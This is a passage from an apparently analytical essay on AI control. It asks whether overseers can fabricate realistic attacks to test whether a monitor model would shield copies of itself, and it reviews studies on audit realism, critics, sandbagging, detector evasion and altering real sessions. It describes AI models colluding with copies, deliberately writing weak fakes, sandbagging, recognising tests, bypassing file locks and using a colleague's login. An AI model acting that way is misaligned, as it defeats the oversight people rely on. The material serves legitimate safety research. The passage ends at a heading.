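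Since p and q now come from the same network, they can differ only because of what came before the attack. A fabricated attack follows a request to write one, while a genuine attack follows whatever led the model to attack without being asked. This difference can still be enough to reveal a fake. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 sometimes disowned short passages that a copy of it had written on request, although it rarely did so once the copy had seen five examples of the model's ordinary answers.

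### Writer or critic

Overseers can also have somebody else write the fakes and use the suspect model as a critic, which objects to whatever looks false in the drafts and picks the most convincing version. A critic needs only the skill that the monitor would use to spot a bad fake, so a copy of the monitor can serve as one even if it can't write a convincing attack itself.

This turns part of premise 5 to the overseers' advantage, because the easier it is for the monitor to spot fakes, the more an honest copy can tell the overseers about the flaws in theirs. A critic can help even if the monitor relies on some habit of its copy that no person has noticed, because the critic should reject drafts that lack the habit, whether or not it can explain why.

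The simplest critic just accepts or rejects each draft. If it accepts a share s of them, and the drafts are independent, then

expected drafts per fake = 1/s.

If the critic accepts 1 draft in 20, each fake takes about 20 drafts. The chance that 60 drafts in a row fail is only about 5% (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A stock of 100 fakes would take about 2,000 drafts, which is practical for a company that runs agents all day.

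But a draft that passes the critic may still fail to fool the monitor, even though both are the same model, because they read it under different conditions. The critic reads the text as a draft, while the monitor checks it for harmful actions, may reason for longer and may have seen related sessions. Small differences like these can reverse a verdict, as rewording the question did when GPT-5.4 judged whether transcripts were tests.

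Suppose 1 draft in 20 would convince the monitor at work, and the critic accepts 90% of those drafts but also 10% of the rest. Out of 200 drafts, it accepts 9 of the 10 convincing ones and 19 of the other 190, so only about a third of the accepted drafts are convincing. If the overseers check the accepted drafts again, and the errors are independent of those in the first check, about 8 convincing drafts and 2 others remain. But a critic that is asked the same question twice will probably repeat its mistakes, so the second check should use different instructions and a different setting.

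Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how much of a filter's apparent success survives a fresh check. They let an auditor go back and replay parts of a staged session, which typically produced eight versions when Sonnet 4.6 was the model under test, and picked the version that Sonnet 4.6 most often mistook for a real session. The picked versions had a realism win rate of 25.8% in the comparisons used for picking, but only 17.6% against a fresh set of real transcripts. The first version of each session, used without picking, scored 13.7%, so about two thirds of the apparent improvement was luck. With Opus 4.8, all of the improvement seems to have been luck, since the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, about the same as for ordinary audits. Both checks used the same judge and instructions, so more of the improvement could disappear when fakes picked by a critic are shown to a deployed monitor.

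Filtering can also make the fakes look too natural. Judges often mistake real harmful chats for tests, so suppose the critic would accept only 40% of genuine attacks. If the overseers use only fakes that it accepts, a natural-looking attack is 2.5 times as probable among the fakes as among the genuine attacks, and a monitor that knew about the filter could exploit this. The overseers would have to keep some awkward drafts to make the fakes match the genuine attacks.

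### Critique and revision in staged tests

The closest experiment to this reply is the main study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, which used the model under test (the target) to improve its own audits. Before each move, such as a user's message or a tool result, the auditor wrote four drafts. One instance of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and another instance chose between the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four resulting drafts went into a knockout, and the auditor used the winner. The researchers ran 149 scenarios and had the target compare the finished audits with real transcripts.

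| Model under test | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model became easier to fool, but all the results were still far below 50%, the level that would mean parity with real transcripts. Sonnet 4.6 was also the auditor throughout, so in its own row a single model was writer, critic, target and judge. That row shows the largest gain, which fits the reply. But Sonnet 4.6 may just be easier to fool than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

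Since the target was both critic and judge, the auditor might have learned to suit one model's quirks without making the audits more realistic in general. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge coding audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5, and the gains remained. Overseers would not mind a fake suited to one model's quirks, provided the model had the same quirks when used as a monitor.

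The experiment also shows the limits of relying on a filter alone. When Sonnet 4.6 chose among up to eight drafts of each move but gave no criticism, the win rate barely improved. When it criticised a single draft over 16 rounds, the rate rose from 9% to 34%. The researchers argue that each critique can remove a particular flaw, while extra drafts only repeat what the auditor tends to write. The figure of 20 drafts per fake assumes that some drafts are free of the flaw. If the writer ends every session too neatly, even 2,000 drafts will all have that flaw, and the overseers will need someone to point it out.

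Critique worked best when the target also ran inside the actual software that developers use for coding agents, with authentic standing instructions and tool definitions. For GPT-5.5, using this software raised the win rate in coding audits from 0.1% to 3%, and adding four rounds of critique raised it to 9%. The combination had the highest win rate for all five models in this part of the study. It was less dependable when the auditor restaged everyday tasks from real sessions, where it sometimes did worse than one method alone.

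Realism may not be a single scale, either. In one set of restaged tasks, Opus 4.7 preferred the sessions inside real software to the ordinary audits in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But when each kind was compared with real sessions, the sessions inside real software won 13.6% of the time and the ordinary audits won 15.8%. The second difference is small, but the same reversal appeared within individual tasks in 13 of 250 cases. A critic that picks the better of two drafts may therefore pick the one that does worse against genuine material.

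### A realistic fake must still be an attack

Critique made the audits more realistic partly by making them less like the tests the researchers had asked for. Judge models scored how faithfully each audit carried out its scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and from 0.89 to 0.79 over Sonnet 4.6's 16 rounds of critique.

In one scenario, an AI system at a power station finds evidence that the operator is hiding its emissions. In the ordinary audit, the system learns that a falsified report will reach the regulator within an hour, and GPT-5.5 overrides an order to stand down. In the version revised after critique, no emission limit has been exceeded, no false report is pending, and the plant manager is available to talk. GPT-5.5 raises one alert through the proper channel and refers the rest to management. The revision makes the scene more believable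 but removes the crisis that prompted the drastic action.

To find out why GPT-5.5's audits drifted so far, Ahlqvist and colleagues took ten drift-prone scenarios and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one of its three roles at a time (target, critic or selector). Faithfulness recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's specific aim in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 also tended to give the auditor finished text to paste in, but forbidding this made no difference, so the problem was the content of its advice.

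The same drift would spoil a fabricated attack. An audit only has to give the target a chance to misbehave, but a fabricated attack has to contain the misbehaviour. If a critic rewrites the deletion of a backup as a cautious clean-up, the monitor does nothing wrong by letting it pass, and overseers who count this as a miss will blame an honest monitor. Overseers therefore need a second check that each accepted draft is still harmful. If 1 draft in 20 looks real and a quarter of those are still harmful, each usable fake takes 80 drafts on average.

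Some of this softening occurs because the critic in the study had to choose the version that looked like real use, and almost all real use is harmless. A fabricated attack needs to resemble a genuine attack, which is harmful too. Overseers could instead ask the critic which version looks like a genuine attack, but a model that has seen few or no genuine attacks might answer poorly.

The trade-off is only partial. Win rates still rose in scenarios where the audit stayed about as faithful as before. Critique also raised them by 11 to 26 percentage points when the auditor restaged everyday coding tasks, which contained no harm to soften. Overseers could get some of the benefit by specifying the harmful action in advance and letting the critic change only what surrounds it.

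### Writing an attack on request

The words "or process" in premise 3 reflect the objection that a requested attack may differ from one the model chose to make. Researchers can't yet test this on attacks because they lack genuine ones, but they have compared lies that models told on request with lies they told without being asked.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answered a neutral question about what a customer was owed, and the researchers counted only cases in which it knew the right answer. It then dealt with the customer, either under pressure to save the company money or under direct orders to deny the claim and invent a reason. Most models lied considerably more under orders. The lies they told under orders also combined more techniques, such as inventing a company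 policy, than the lies they told under pressure alone.

If attacks follow the same pattern as these lies, requested attacks will be more elaborate than genuine ones, and a monitor could take an elaborate attack as a sign of fabrication. But the orders explicitly required an invented reason, which might explain some of the extra technique. Overseers could ask for simpler attacks, though they would need genuine examples to know how simple the attacks should be.

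Overseers might get better material by putting the working model under pressure than by telling it to write an attack. They could give it a motive to do harm in a staged setting, without mentioning attacks, and record what it does. The result would be closer to a self-chosen attack than anything written on request. How many attacks this produces would depend on the model. In the customer-service study, some models lied in several kinds of case under pressure alone, but others rarely did. If a model hides its intentions whenever it suspects a test, overseers would get no attacks from it this way.

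*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested three lie detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. When researchers told models to lie about trivia, the detectors were right 81 to 85% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They were right only 50 to 65% of the time on models the researchers had trained to lie habitually, for example by denying that they had a belief about the user's sex when they did.

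So a lie on request and a lie from training can look different inside the same kind of model. This supports the objection only indirectly, because a trained habit is not a free choice either, and the two sets of lies concerned different subjects. And because a monitor reads text, an internal difference helps it only if the difference affects what its copy writes.

If the copy is told to write an attack, it may mention that instruction in its written reasoning, and a monitor that sees the reasoning can then identify the fake immediately. To prevent this, overseers must either remove the reasoning, which looks suspicious if genuine sessions include it, or ask the copy to invent an attacker's thoughts. Cooney and colleagues found that a judge that read the reasoning of models trained to lie was right 82% of the time, although this was partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning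 revealed what they believed.

Researchers who collect lies from models already distinguish lies a model was asked to tell from lies it chose to tell. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a model wrote both a truthful and a deceptive answer to each prompt, and another model checked them. About 90% of prompts yielded a usable pair, which suggests that a filter need not discard many examples when the task is short and easy to check. The answers were closer to the model's own style than lies from other sources were. The researchers still describe them as "not strictly on-policy", meaning not what the model would normally produce, because they had prompted it to deceive and then selected among the results.

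*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether a staged example is really strategic deception, meaning deception that a model plans to get its way. Overseers would have the same difficulty with staged attacks. A model asked for sabotage may draw on the stories and security reports it has read and produce what people expect sabotage to look like.

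### If the model writes badly on purpose

A model that wanted its copies' attacks to succeed would have a reason to write poor fakes. It wouldn't need to agree on this with the monitor beforehand, because any capable monitor can recognise a clumsy fake. If the model were a critic instead, it could praise the weak drafts and reject the good ones. But a critic that only chooses among drafts written by others has less opportunity to sabotage the fakes than a writer, which controls every word.

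A model can also write weak fakes for innocent reasons. In the audit study, Opus 4.8 more often refused to give feedback, or ran into content filters, when the stakes in a scenario were high. Training a model to avoid harm may make it unwilling to write attacks, so overseers who see weak fakes can't assume that the model is protecting anybody.

In *Evaluation Awareness*, the think tank IAPS says there is growing evidence that models already underperform deliberately on some tests. This doesn't show that they would do the same when writing fakes, which would require them to care what happens to their copies. Ahlqvist and colleagues expect that researchers could discover such collusion in current and near-future models.

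The usual answer is that training can draw out an ability that a model is holding back. Joe Carlsmith (2023) makes this idea precise in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, where sandbagging means deliberately underperforming. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then they can get it to do the task with existing training methods. His example, taken from Carl Shulman, is a computer that shows a blue banana on its screen only if somebody has hacked it. People who don't know how to hack the computer can still see the banana and reward the model when it appears.

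Overseers can check that a draft of a fabricated attack does harm, that its commands run and that its files are consistent. They most want to know whether the monitor would take it for genuine, but this is harder to check because the obvious model to ask is a copy of the one they suspect. If any capable model can easily spot fakes, as premise 5 suggests, they can ask a different model, and the hypothesis applies fairly well. If the monitor relies on a test only it knows, they can't check whether a draft would pass, so they have no basis for rewarding the model that writes the drafts.

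The experimental evidence is encouraging when good examples are available. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models built to hold back an ability could keep doing so when training only rewarded good results, but quickly regained the ability when they were trained on good examples. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model they had built.

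Recognising which models were underperforming was much harder. In the same study, a team that didn't know how the models had been made classified only one of five correctly at first, and two of five after it was allowed to train them. Comparing the suspect's fakes with what it should be able to produce is therefore a poor way for overseers to tell whether it is underperforming. They would do better to train it on good examples without waiting for evidence that it is underperforming on purpose.

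Taylor and colleagues also found that training worked only when the demonstration came from the task on which the model was underperforming. Overseers would therefore need at least one convincing attack from another source, either a genuine one they had caught or a fake by a fabricator they trust. The study used tasks with clear right answers, whereas writing a believable attack is open-ended. The researchers also warn that models trained to underperform may recover more easily than a model with its own reasons for holding back, which is the kind of model overseers are worried about.

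Training also changes the fabricator. A model that has practised on other people's attacks is no longer an exact copy of the monitor, and it may pick up the style of its examples. That would bring back some of the difference in authorship that overseers hoped to remove. One demonstration should have little effect, but long training on an outsider's fakes could make the model's own fakes resemble them.

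## Does a red team of equal ability close the gap?

Overseers who distrust the suspect model can have a red team of people, trusted models or both write the fabricated attacks instead. A red team as capable as the suspect can match it in quality, meaning that the team's attacks would work as well as the suspect's own. The team also needs to match the suspect in distribution, meaning that it produces each kind of session as often as the suspect would, so that nobody can tell from a session who wrote it. Even an excellent red team may fail to match the distribution, because it may have recognisable habits.

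### Equal strength, different habits

Two chess players with the same rating can expect to score equally against each other. But if one opens with the king's pawn in 70% of games and the other in 40%, someone who knows this and sees only the first move can correctly guess who played it 65% of the time.

Real players are far more recognisable than that over many games. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that used 100 games by an unknown player to pick that player out of thousands with 98% accuracy. The players' ratings ranged from 1,000 to 2,000, so differences in strength may have helped. But the program also worked on grandmasters, even though it was trained on amateurs.

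In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), models trained on one person's games also predicted that person's blunders. Mistakes therefore vary by person, so a red team that fails as often as the suspect may still fail in different cases.

The same study shows that a discriminator's accuracy depends on how much evidence it has. The models identified one of 400 players 98.3% of the time from every move of 100 games, but only 11% of the time from ten games without the first 15 moves on each side. Guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time, so the player's style was still detectable in the smaller sample, but only weakly. A monitor reading a single session might have similarly little evidence, because a session of 300 steps contains roughly as many decisions as eight chess games, at about 40 moves per player.

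A red team could narrow the gap by studying the suspect, as these chess models did. The team has plenty of the suspect's ordinary work to study, but few or no attacks.

### What a stronger fabricator buys

Audits give some idea of how much realism improves with the fabricator's ability. Kissane and colleagues repeated their experiment on three harmless coding tasks, replacing the original auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the weaker Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.5. Opus staged more realistic sessions than Haiku "across the board". Real instructions and codebases improved both models' sessions, so the stronger model still needed them. Because the tasks were harmless, the experiment can't show whether a stronger auditor would also make a harmful scenario more believable.

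The result also depends on the judge's ability, so Kissane and colleagues compared three judges, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, on their reward-hacking audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that stronger judges were much harder to fool.

The closest test of equal ability is an audit in which the same model acts as auditor and judge. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, and Ahlqvist and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6. Even with real materials or repeated critique, the staged sessions won no more than about a third of the comparisons, well short of parity. However, these auditors had to improvise a whole session, while a red team could spend days on one fake.

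Good materials can partly make up for a less convincing fabricator. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 stage coding audits, which three other models rated for realism from 1 to 10. In the reward-hacking audits, Grok's sessions scored 6.3 and 6.8 with two different target models. Giving Grok a real codebase raised these scores to 7.5 and 8.3. The other scores were already between 7.4 and 8.7, and adding the codebase changed them by at most 0.6.

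The codebase also made Grok's audits less effective at provoking reward hacking. The reward hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 with one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 with the other. Red teams that write the harmful action themselves avoid this problem, but a rival company's model might refuse to write the fakes even if it is strong enough to do so. GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked some of the harmful audits as a possible cybersecurity risk.

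### How the contest changes as models improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to describe what equal ability means. They had models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles, on the Elo scale that chess players use, and the researchers compare these with its general ability. Applied to fabricated attacks, with F as the red team's rating for making fakes and M as the monitor's rating for spotting them, their formula becomes

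chance that a fake passes = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − F)/400)).

A red team and a monitor of equal general ability are evenly matched only if their skill at fabricating attacks (F) equals their skill at spotting them (M). Suppose both are models with a rating of 1,200 for spotting fakes and 1,000 for making them. The red team would get 24% of its fakes past the monitor, and would need another 200 points of fabricating skill to reach 50%. If each point of general ability adds only half a point of that skill, the red team would have to be 400 points stronger overall.

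In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than the deceiver. One was Mafia, a party game in which the players try to identify a hidden killer. In the other two, a debate before a judge and a simulated escape, stronger deceivers did hardly any better than weak ones. The exception was a game of hiding flaws in computer programs. Stronger models did better there because their flaws worked more often, but their working flaws were no harder to spot.

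If fabricated attacks followed this pattern, a red team of equal ability would fall further behind the monitor with each generation. But the games are simple, and none required the deceiver to imitate a particular model.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found across more than 600 pairings that stronger models were better at provoking misbehaviour in other models. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is a good reason not to use a red team weaker than the suspect, but the study did not test whether a red team can deceive a model about who wrote something.

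### Fabricators trained against detectors

Research on machine-written text has a longer record of testing fabricators against discriminators of similar strength. In *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023), of the Swiss university EPFL, took two small language models of almost equal size and trained one to write and the other to detect its writing.

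The writer and the detector were the same size, but the outcome depended heavily on the writer's access to genuine examples, which red teams mostly lack. When the writer had first trained on the human texts that the detector used for comparison, the detector could not learn to tell the writer's text from those. Without that training, the detector was right about 90% of the time and the writer never learned to evade it. With partial training, the writer learned to evade the detector, but its text deteriorated. The models were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

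Later work shows that a model can learn to fool a detector without getting better at imitating the real thing. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a model that learned to get 98.5% of its texts past a stand-in detector, up from 1.5%, by simplifying its language rather than writing more like a person.

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained models to fool one common detector, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. But a second detector, which compared each text's style with 100 earlier examples of the same model's writing, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training against the style detector itself worked no better. A monitor familiar with the red team's model might also recognise its style in fabricated attacks that had passed every other test.

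The same researchers then built a system that rewrote text to imitate particular human authors. It evaded every detector they tried when the detector had only one text to examine. Detectors succeeded only when they could examine many texts from one source. On Reddit comments, the system stayed hard to detect with up to 50 texts, whereas five were enough to detect the earlier method. The red team's equivalent would be to imitate the particular suspect instead of removing whatever looks fake.

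Success against known detectors may also carry over to unknown ones. *StealthRL* (2026) reports that a model trained against several detectors at once also fooled two that were not used in its training. A red team is therefore better off targeting a varied set of discriminators than any single one.

### Does the advantage go to whoever adapts last?

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, followed several rounds of building detectors and evading them. The previous year's winning method got 57 to 99% of texts past an existing detector, depending on which model wrote them. After the researchers retrained a detector on such texts, it missed at most 2.5%. They then tried kinds of writing unlike anything in its training data, and the best of these fooled it 80% of the time.

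Moving last did not always help the detector. When the researchers retrained it with human prose of the unfamiliar kind, it missed 85% of the same fakes, slightly more than before. The researchers also had a model copy five of the detector's own examples of human writing, but fewer than 1% of the results got past the detector.

That failure is discouraging for overseers, because their fakes have to imitate genuine attacks, so they can't avoid detection by switching to unfamiliar kinds of writing. But the detector had trained on large labelled collections of human and machine text, which a monitor would probably lack.

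Contests like this last only a few rounds. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on AI use in academic publishing, concludes that how evaders adapt to defences over the long run "remains an open empirical question".

Overseers have one advantage over the people in these contests, which is that they can adapt last. A deployed monitor usually keeps the same weights until it is replaced, while the red team can keep revising its fakes. But this advantage is worth much less because the red team learns little from the monitor's reactions about whether its changes helped. A monitor that reports a fabricated attack may be honest, or it may have recognised the fake. If it stays silent, the fake may have fooled it into shielding its copy, or it may be an honest monitor that missed the attack.

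### How would a red team know that it had succeeded?

The red team needs a discriminator that is as good as the monitor and answers honestly. The suspect model has the ability but might lie about whether an attack is fake, just as it might when acting as a critic, so overseers need substitutes for it.

People and trained detectors notice different things. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested three ways of choosing words with GPT-2. The text that people found hardest to recognise as machine-generated was the easiest for a trained detector. People were right about it 64% of the time and the detector 88%. On the text that people recognised best, they were right 77% of the time and the detector 81%.

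Other models disagree as well. Galat and Rizoiu found that the methods that best fooled one group of detectors were among the easiest for another group to catch. Slater and colleagues used three judges, who barely agreed on realism, scoring at most 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute the low score to most of the ratings falling in a narrow band. Another model can show that a fake is bad by spotting it, but a fake that gets past it may still contain a mark that only the monitor would notice.

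Training a discriminator on labelled sessions is a stronger test than asking a model for its opinion. The discriminator could even be a copy of the suspect, since training rewards correct answers and makes it harder for the copy to conceal what it can detect. But genuine sessions to train it on are hard to find. Ippolito and colleagues found that detectors trained on one kind of machine text did poorly on another, so the red team would need a new discriminator whenever it changed how it fabricated sessions.

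Overseers might also try to read the monitor's suspicions from its internal activity, because its written reasoning may not mention them. When Britain's AI Security Institute asked models after a session whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

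The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one on a small Llama model to separate exam questions from real user requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of real requests as tests when they were in exam format. This error fell to 7.2% when the training examples included exam questions and real requests in both formats. A probe for fabricated attacks could likewise learn to detect harm, or a template, instead of the monitor's suspicion.

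*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check such tools. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, without mentioning that suspicion in its reasoning. Telling the model that it was not being tested cut its use of the sign to below 1%. The researchers then tried to use the model's earlier internal activity to predict whether the sign would appear.

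Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66. A method that translates internal activity into likely words reached 0.72, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity reached 0.63. These were the best of many versions, so the figures overstate how well the methods work. The trained model also rarely used its sign in agent sessions, even when told it was in a test, so the study provides little evidence about the sessions a monitor reads. These tools are currently too unreliable to certify a fake.

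That leaves comparison with known real cases, which doesn't require anybody to judge realism. Overseers can show the monitor real attacks they have already caught, mixed in with fabricated ones, and see whether it reports both equally often. If it reports all of n real cases, and its decisions are independent, they can be 95% confident that its rate of silence on such cases is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

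With 10 cases the limit is about 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. Few overseers will have 59 genuine attacks, and a monitor may recognise a famous one. Deciding what counts as an attack is also difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that labelling strategic deception requires claims about what a model believes and wants, and that real cases are valuable examples but not enough on their own. A deleted backup may be sabotage or a blunder, and a monitor that reports blunders faithfully could still conceal sabotage.

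## Is it easier to alter a real session than to invent one?

A company that runs agents all day has far more real sessions than any red team could write. Overseers can change or extend a small part of one of these sessions, so that most of what the monitor reads is real. Anthropic has done this to test its own monitor.

Total variation distance (TV), the largest gap that any test could find between genuine and fabricated sessions, gives a rough idea of the benefit of altering a real session. Suppose each ordinary invented step adds at most 0.001 to the TV, and the harmful step, which is harder to imitate, adds at most 0.2. If the overseers invent all 300 steps of a session, including the harmful one, the TV is at most 0.499 and a discriminator's AUROC is at most 0.87. If they invent only ten steps, including the harmful one, these limits fall to 0.209 and 0.69.

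Nearly all of that 0.209 comes from the harmful step. Keeping even more of the real session would hardly reduce it, because

TV of the whole session = average TV of the altered part, given the real part before it.

An ideal discriminator would use the genuine material only to check whether the altered part fits it, but a real monitor has limited attention and may overlook a short false passage in a long genuine record.

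The formula assumes that the overseers' openings are like the ones that precede genuine attacks. A model that attacks on its own chooses when to act, perhaps in a session where it has access to passwords and nobody is watching closely. If overseers inserted attacks into sessions picked at random, many would appear where no sensible attacker would act. Those sessions would look wrong even if the openings were real and the attacks were well written.

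### Continuing a real session

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* extends real sessions to study overeagerness, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what its user asked for. The researchers started from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They kept sessions in which Claude Code had written all the code, removed those with known misbehaviour, and drew 100 from 41 projects.

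They then wrote three scenarios. In one, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked. In another, its login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. In the third, the user only asks questions, so the agent has no reason to change anything.

For each session and scenario, a model read the record and picked a natural place to cut it, always just before a message from the user. The model under test then took over as the agent, while an auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, played the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. Judges read the whole session but scored only what happened after the cut. Testing three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) produced 900 audits.

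The auditor had less to invent than in an ordinary audit, because the project, the task and the user's way of writing were already there. It still had to make up believable details, and its instructions warned against directories with only two files and people called Sarah Chen, a name that models overuse.

To measure realism, the researchers had a judge compare each of 90 audits, based on ten of the sessions, with 30 other real sessions. The continued sessions had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions they came from and 0.29 for audits of the same scenarios that the auditor invented from scratch. Differences in length did not explain the match between continuations and originals, which had win rates of 0.44 and 0.45 when cut to the same length.

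Of the 30 comparison sessions, 20 were harmless and 10 contained real misbehaviour. The 10 were included to stop the judge from picking out audits by their misbehaviour alone, but they only weaken this shortcut. If a judge always took the misbehaving session for the staged one, and guessed when both misbehaved, a misbehaving audit would still win only about 17% of the time.

This judge does not seem to have worked that way. Models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94% of all locked-file audits, yet the audits in the realism test scored only 0.009 below their original sessions. This is mildly encouraging for fabricating attacks, because it suggests that misbehaviour need not make a real session look staged. But the result may not extend to sabotage, which is much more alarming than unlocking a file to finish a job.

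The models under test rarely voiced suspicion either. In 5 of the 900 audits, a model seemed unsure whether the situation was real, compared with 1 in 100 of the real sessions. In one of these audits, Kimi K3 said that a version code the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value".

### How good was the judge?

The 90 audits came from only ten original sessions, and 92% of the variation in their win rates was between those sessions, so they are closer to ten independent observations than to 90. The 95% confidence interval is still fairly narrow, placing continuations between 0.040 below and 0.015 above the originals.

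The choice of judge is a bigger problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash took wholly invented audits for real 29% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made that mistake less than 5% of the time in the studies by Kissane and colleagues and Ahlqvist and colleagues. Those studies used different scenarios and real sessions, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. The prompt for the from-scratch audits in the continuation study also instructed the auditor to observe without applying pressure, which may have made the audits more natural.

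Still, a judge that finds so little wrong with a fully invented session could easily miss the flaws in three invented exchanges. The result shows that continuing a session works better than inventing one with this judge, but not that a stronger judge would also miss the flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the auditor and the judge, so it may have rated the invented text as natural because it had written it.

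The judge also had a harder task than a monitor might. It had to say which of two whole sessions was real, and much of each continued session was real. A monitor that knew overseers altered real sessions could focus on the recent steps and look for a change.

In these sessions, a Claude model wrote everything before the cut, and a different company's model wrote the agent's part afterwards. The researchers did not measure whether the models under test noticed that the earlier messages were not their own, although some models can detect such insertions. Overseers could avoid this change of model by having the working model continue its own sessions.

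### Changing a single reply

OpenAI's deployment simulation alters even less of the record. Williams and colleagues developed it to predict, before a release, how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and, after the release, compared the counts with those from real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

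They tested realism in three ways, all using GPT-5.2. One instance judged whether each conversation was a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for discussion of how somebody would check or score its work. On all three measures, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The gap was much larger for standard tests. Reasoning about checking or scoring appeared in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62 to 76% of alignment tests.

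A factor of 2.6 is small compared with those differences, but simulated conversations could still be detectably different from real ones. If the judge labels 5.38% of real conversations as tests, it could label up to 14% of the simulated ones and stay within that factor. The experiment was also an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations and no user message or tool had to be invented.

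LURE, a 2026 method by Ivanov and Africa, adds slightly more. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, it replays a real agent session and appends one new request that tests the model's alignment. A single message is easier to write convincingly than a whole exchange, but some scenarios need several messages. The one with the colleague's login, for example, needs a request, a failed login and a chance to find the file.

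### Inventing what the tools return

Agents make the job harder because they act on things outside the conversation. If a new model runs a different command from the one in the original session, somebody has to supply the result. Overseers have the same problem when they alter a command in a real session, because they cannot run the new command on live systems if it is meant to do damage.

Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the results. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had been the original agent, GPT-5.5 replaced it for the final turn, and another instance of GPT-5.4 played the tools. The simulator could draw on four kinds of real material:

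- the original session, so that a repeated command got the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a database of past commands and their results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

A GPT-5.4 discriminator then received the shared opening and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Each kind of material helped on its own, and the gains added up.

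This is some of the best evidence that a red team of equal ability can succeed. The same model made the tool results and judged them, and it reached parity when given good materials. The discriminator could also compare the endings side by side and check them against the identical opening. Its first version was weak, but over eight rounds the researchers had agents improve the instructions for both the discriminator and the simulator.

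The result is less conclusive about monitors meant to detect fakes. The discriminator worked from written instructions without training on labelled examples, and a newer model might do better. The simulator also only had to answer commands that GPT-5.5 had chosen to run, mostly during ordinary work, and did not have to supply an attack.

Realistic sessions can also misrepresent how often something happens. The simulation of ChatGPT use underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and the researchers think they have since fixed the main cause.

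Overseers who collected misbehaviour this way would have ended up with far too few examples of calculator hacking. Even if each example looked real, the shortage would be a sign that the set was fabricated.

### The harmful step

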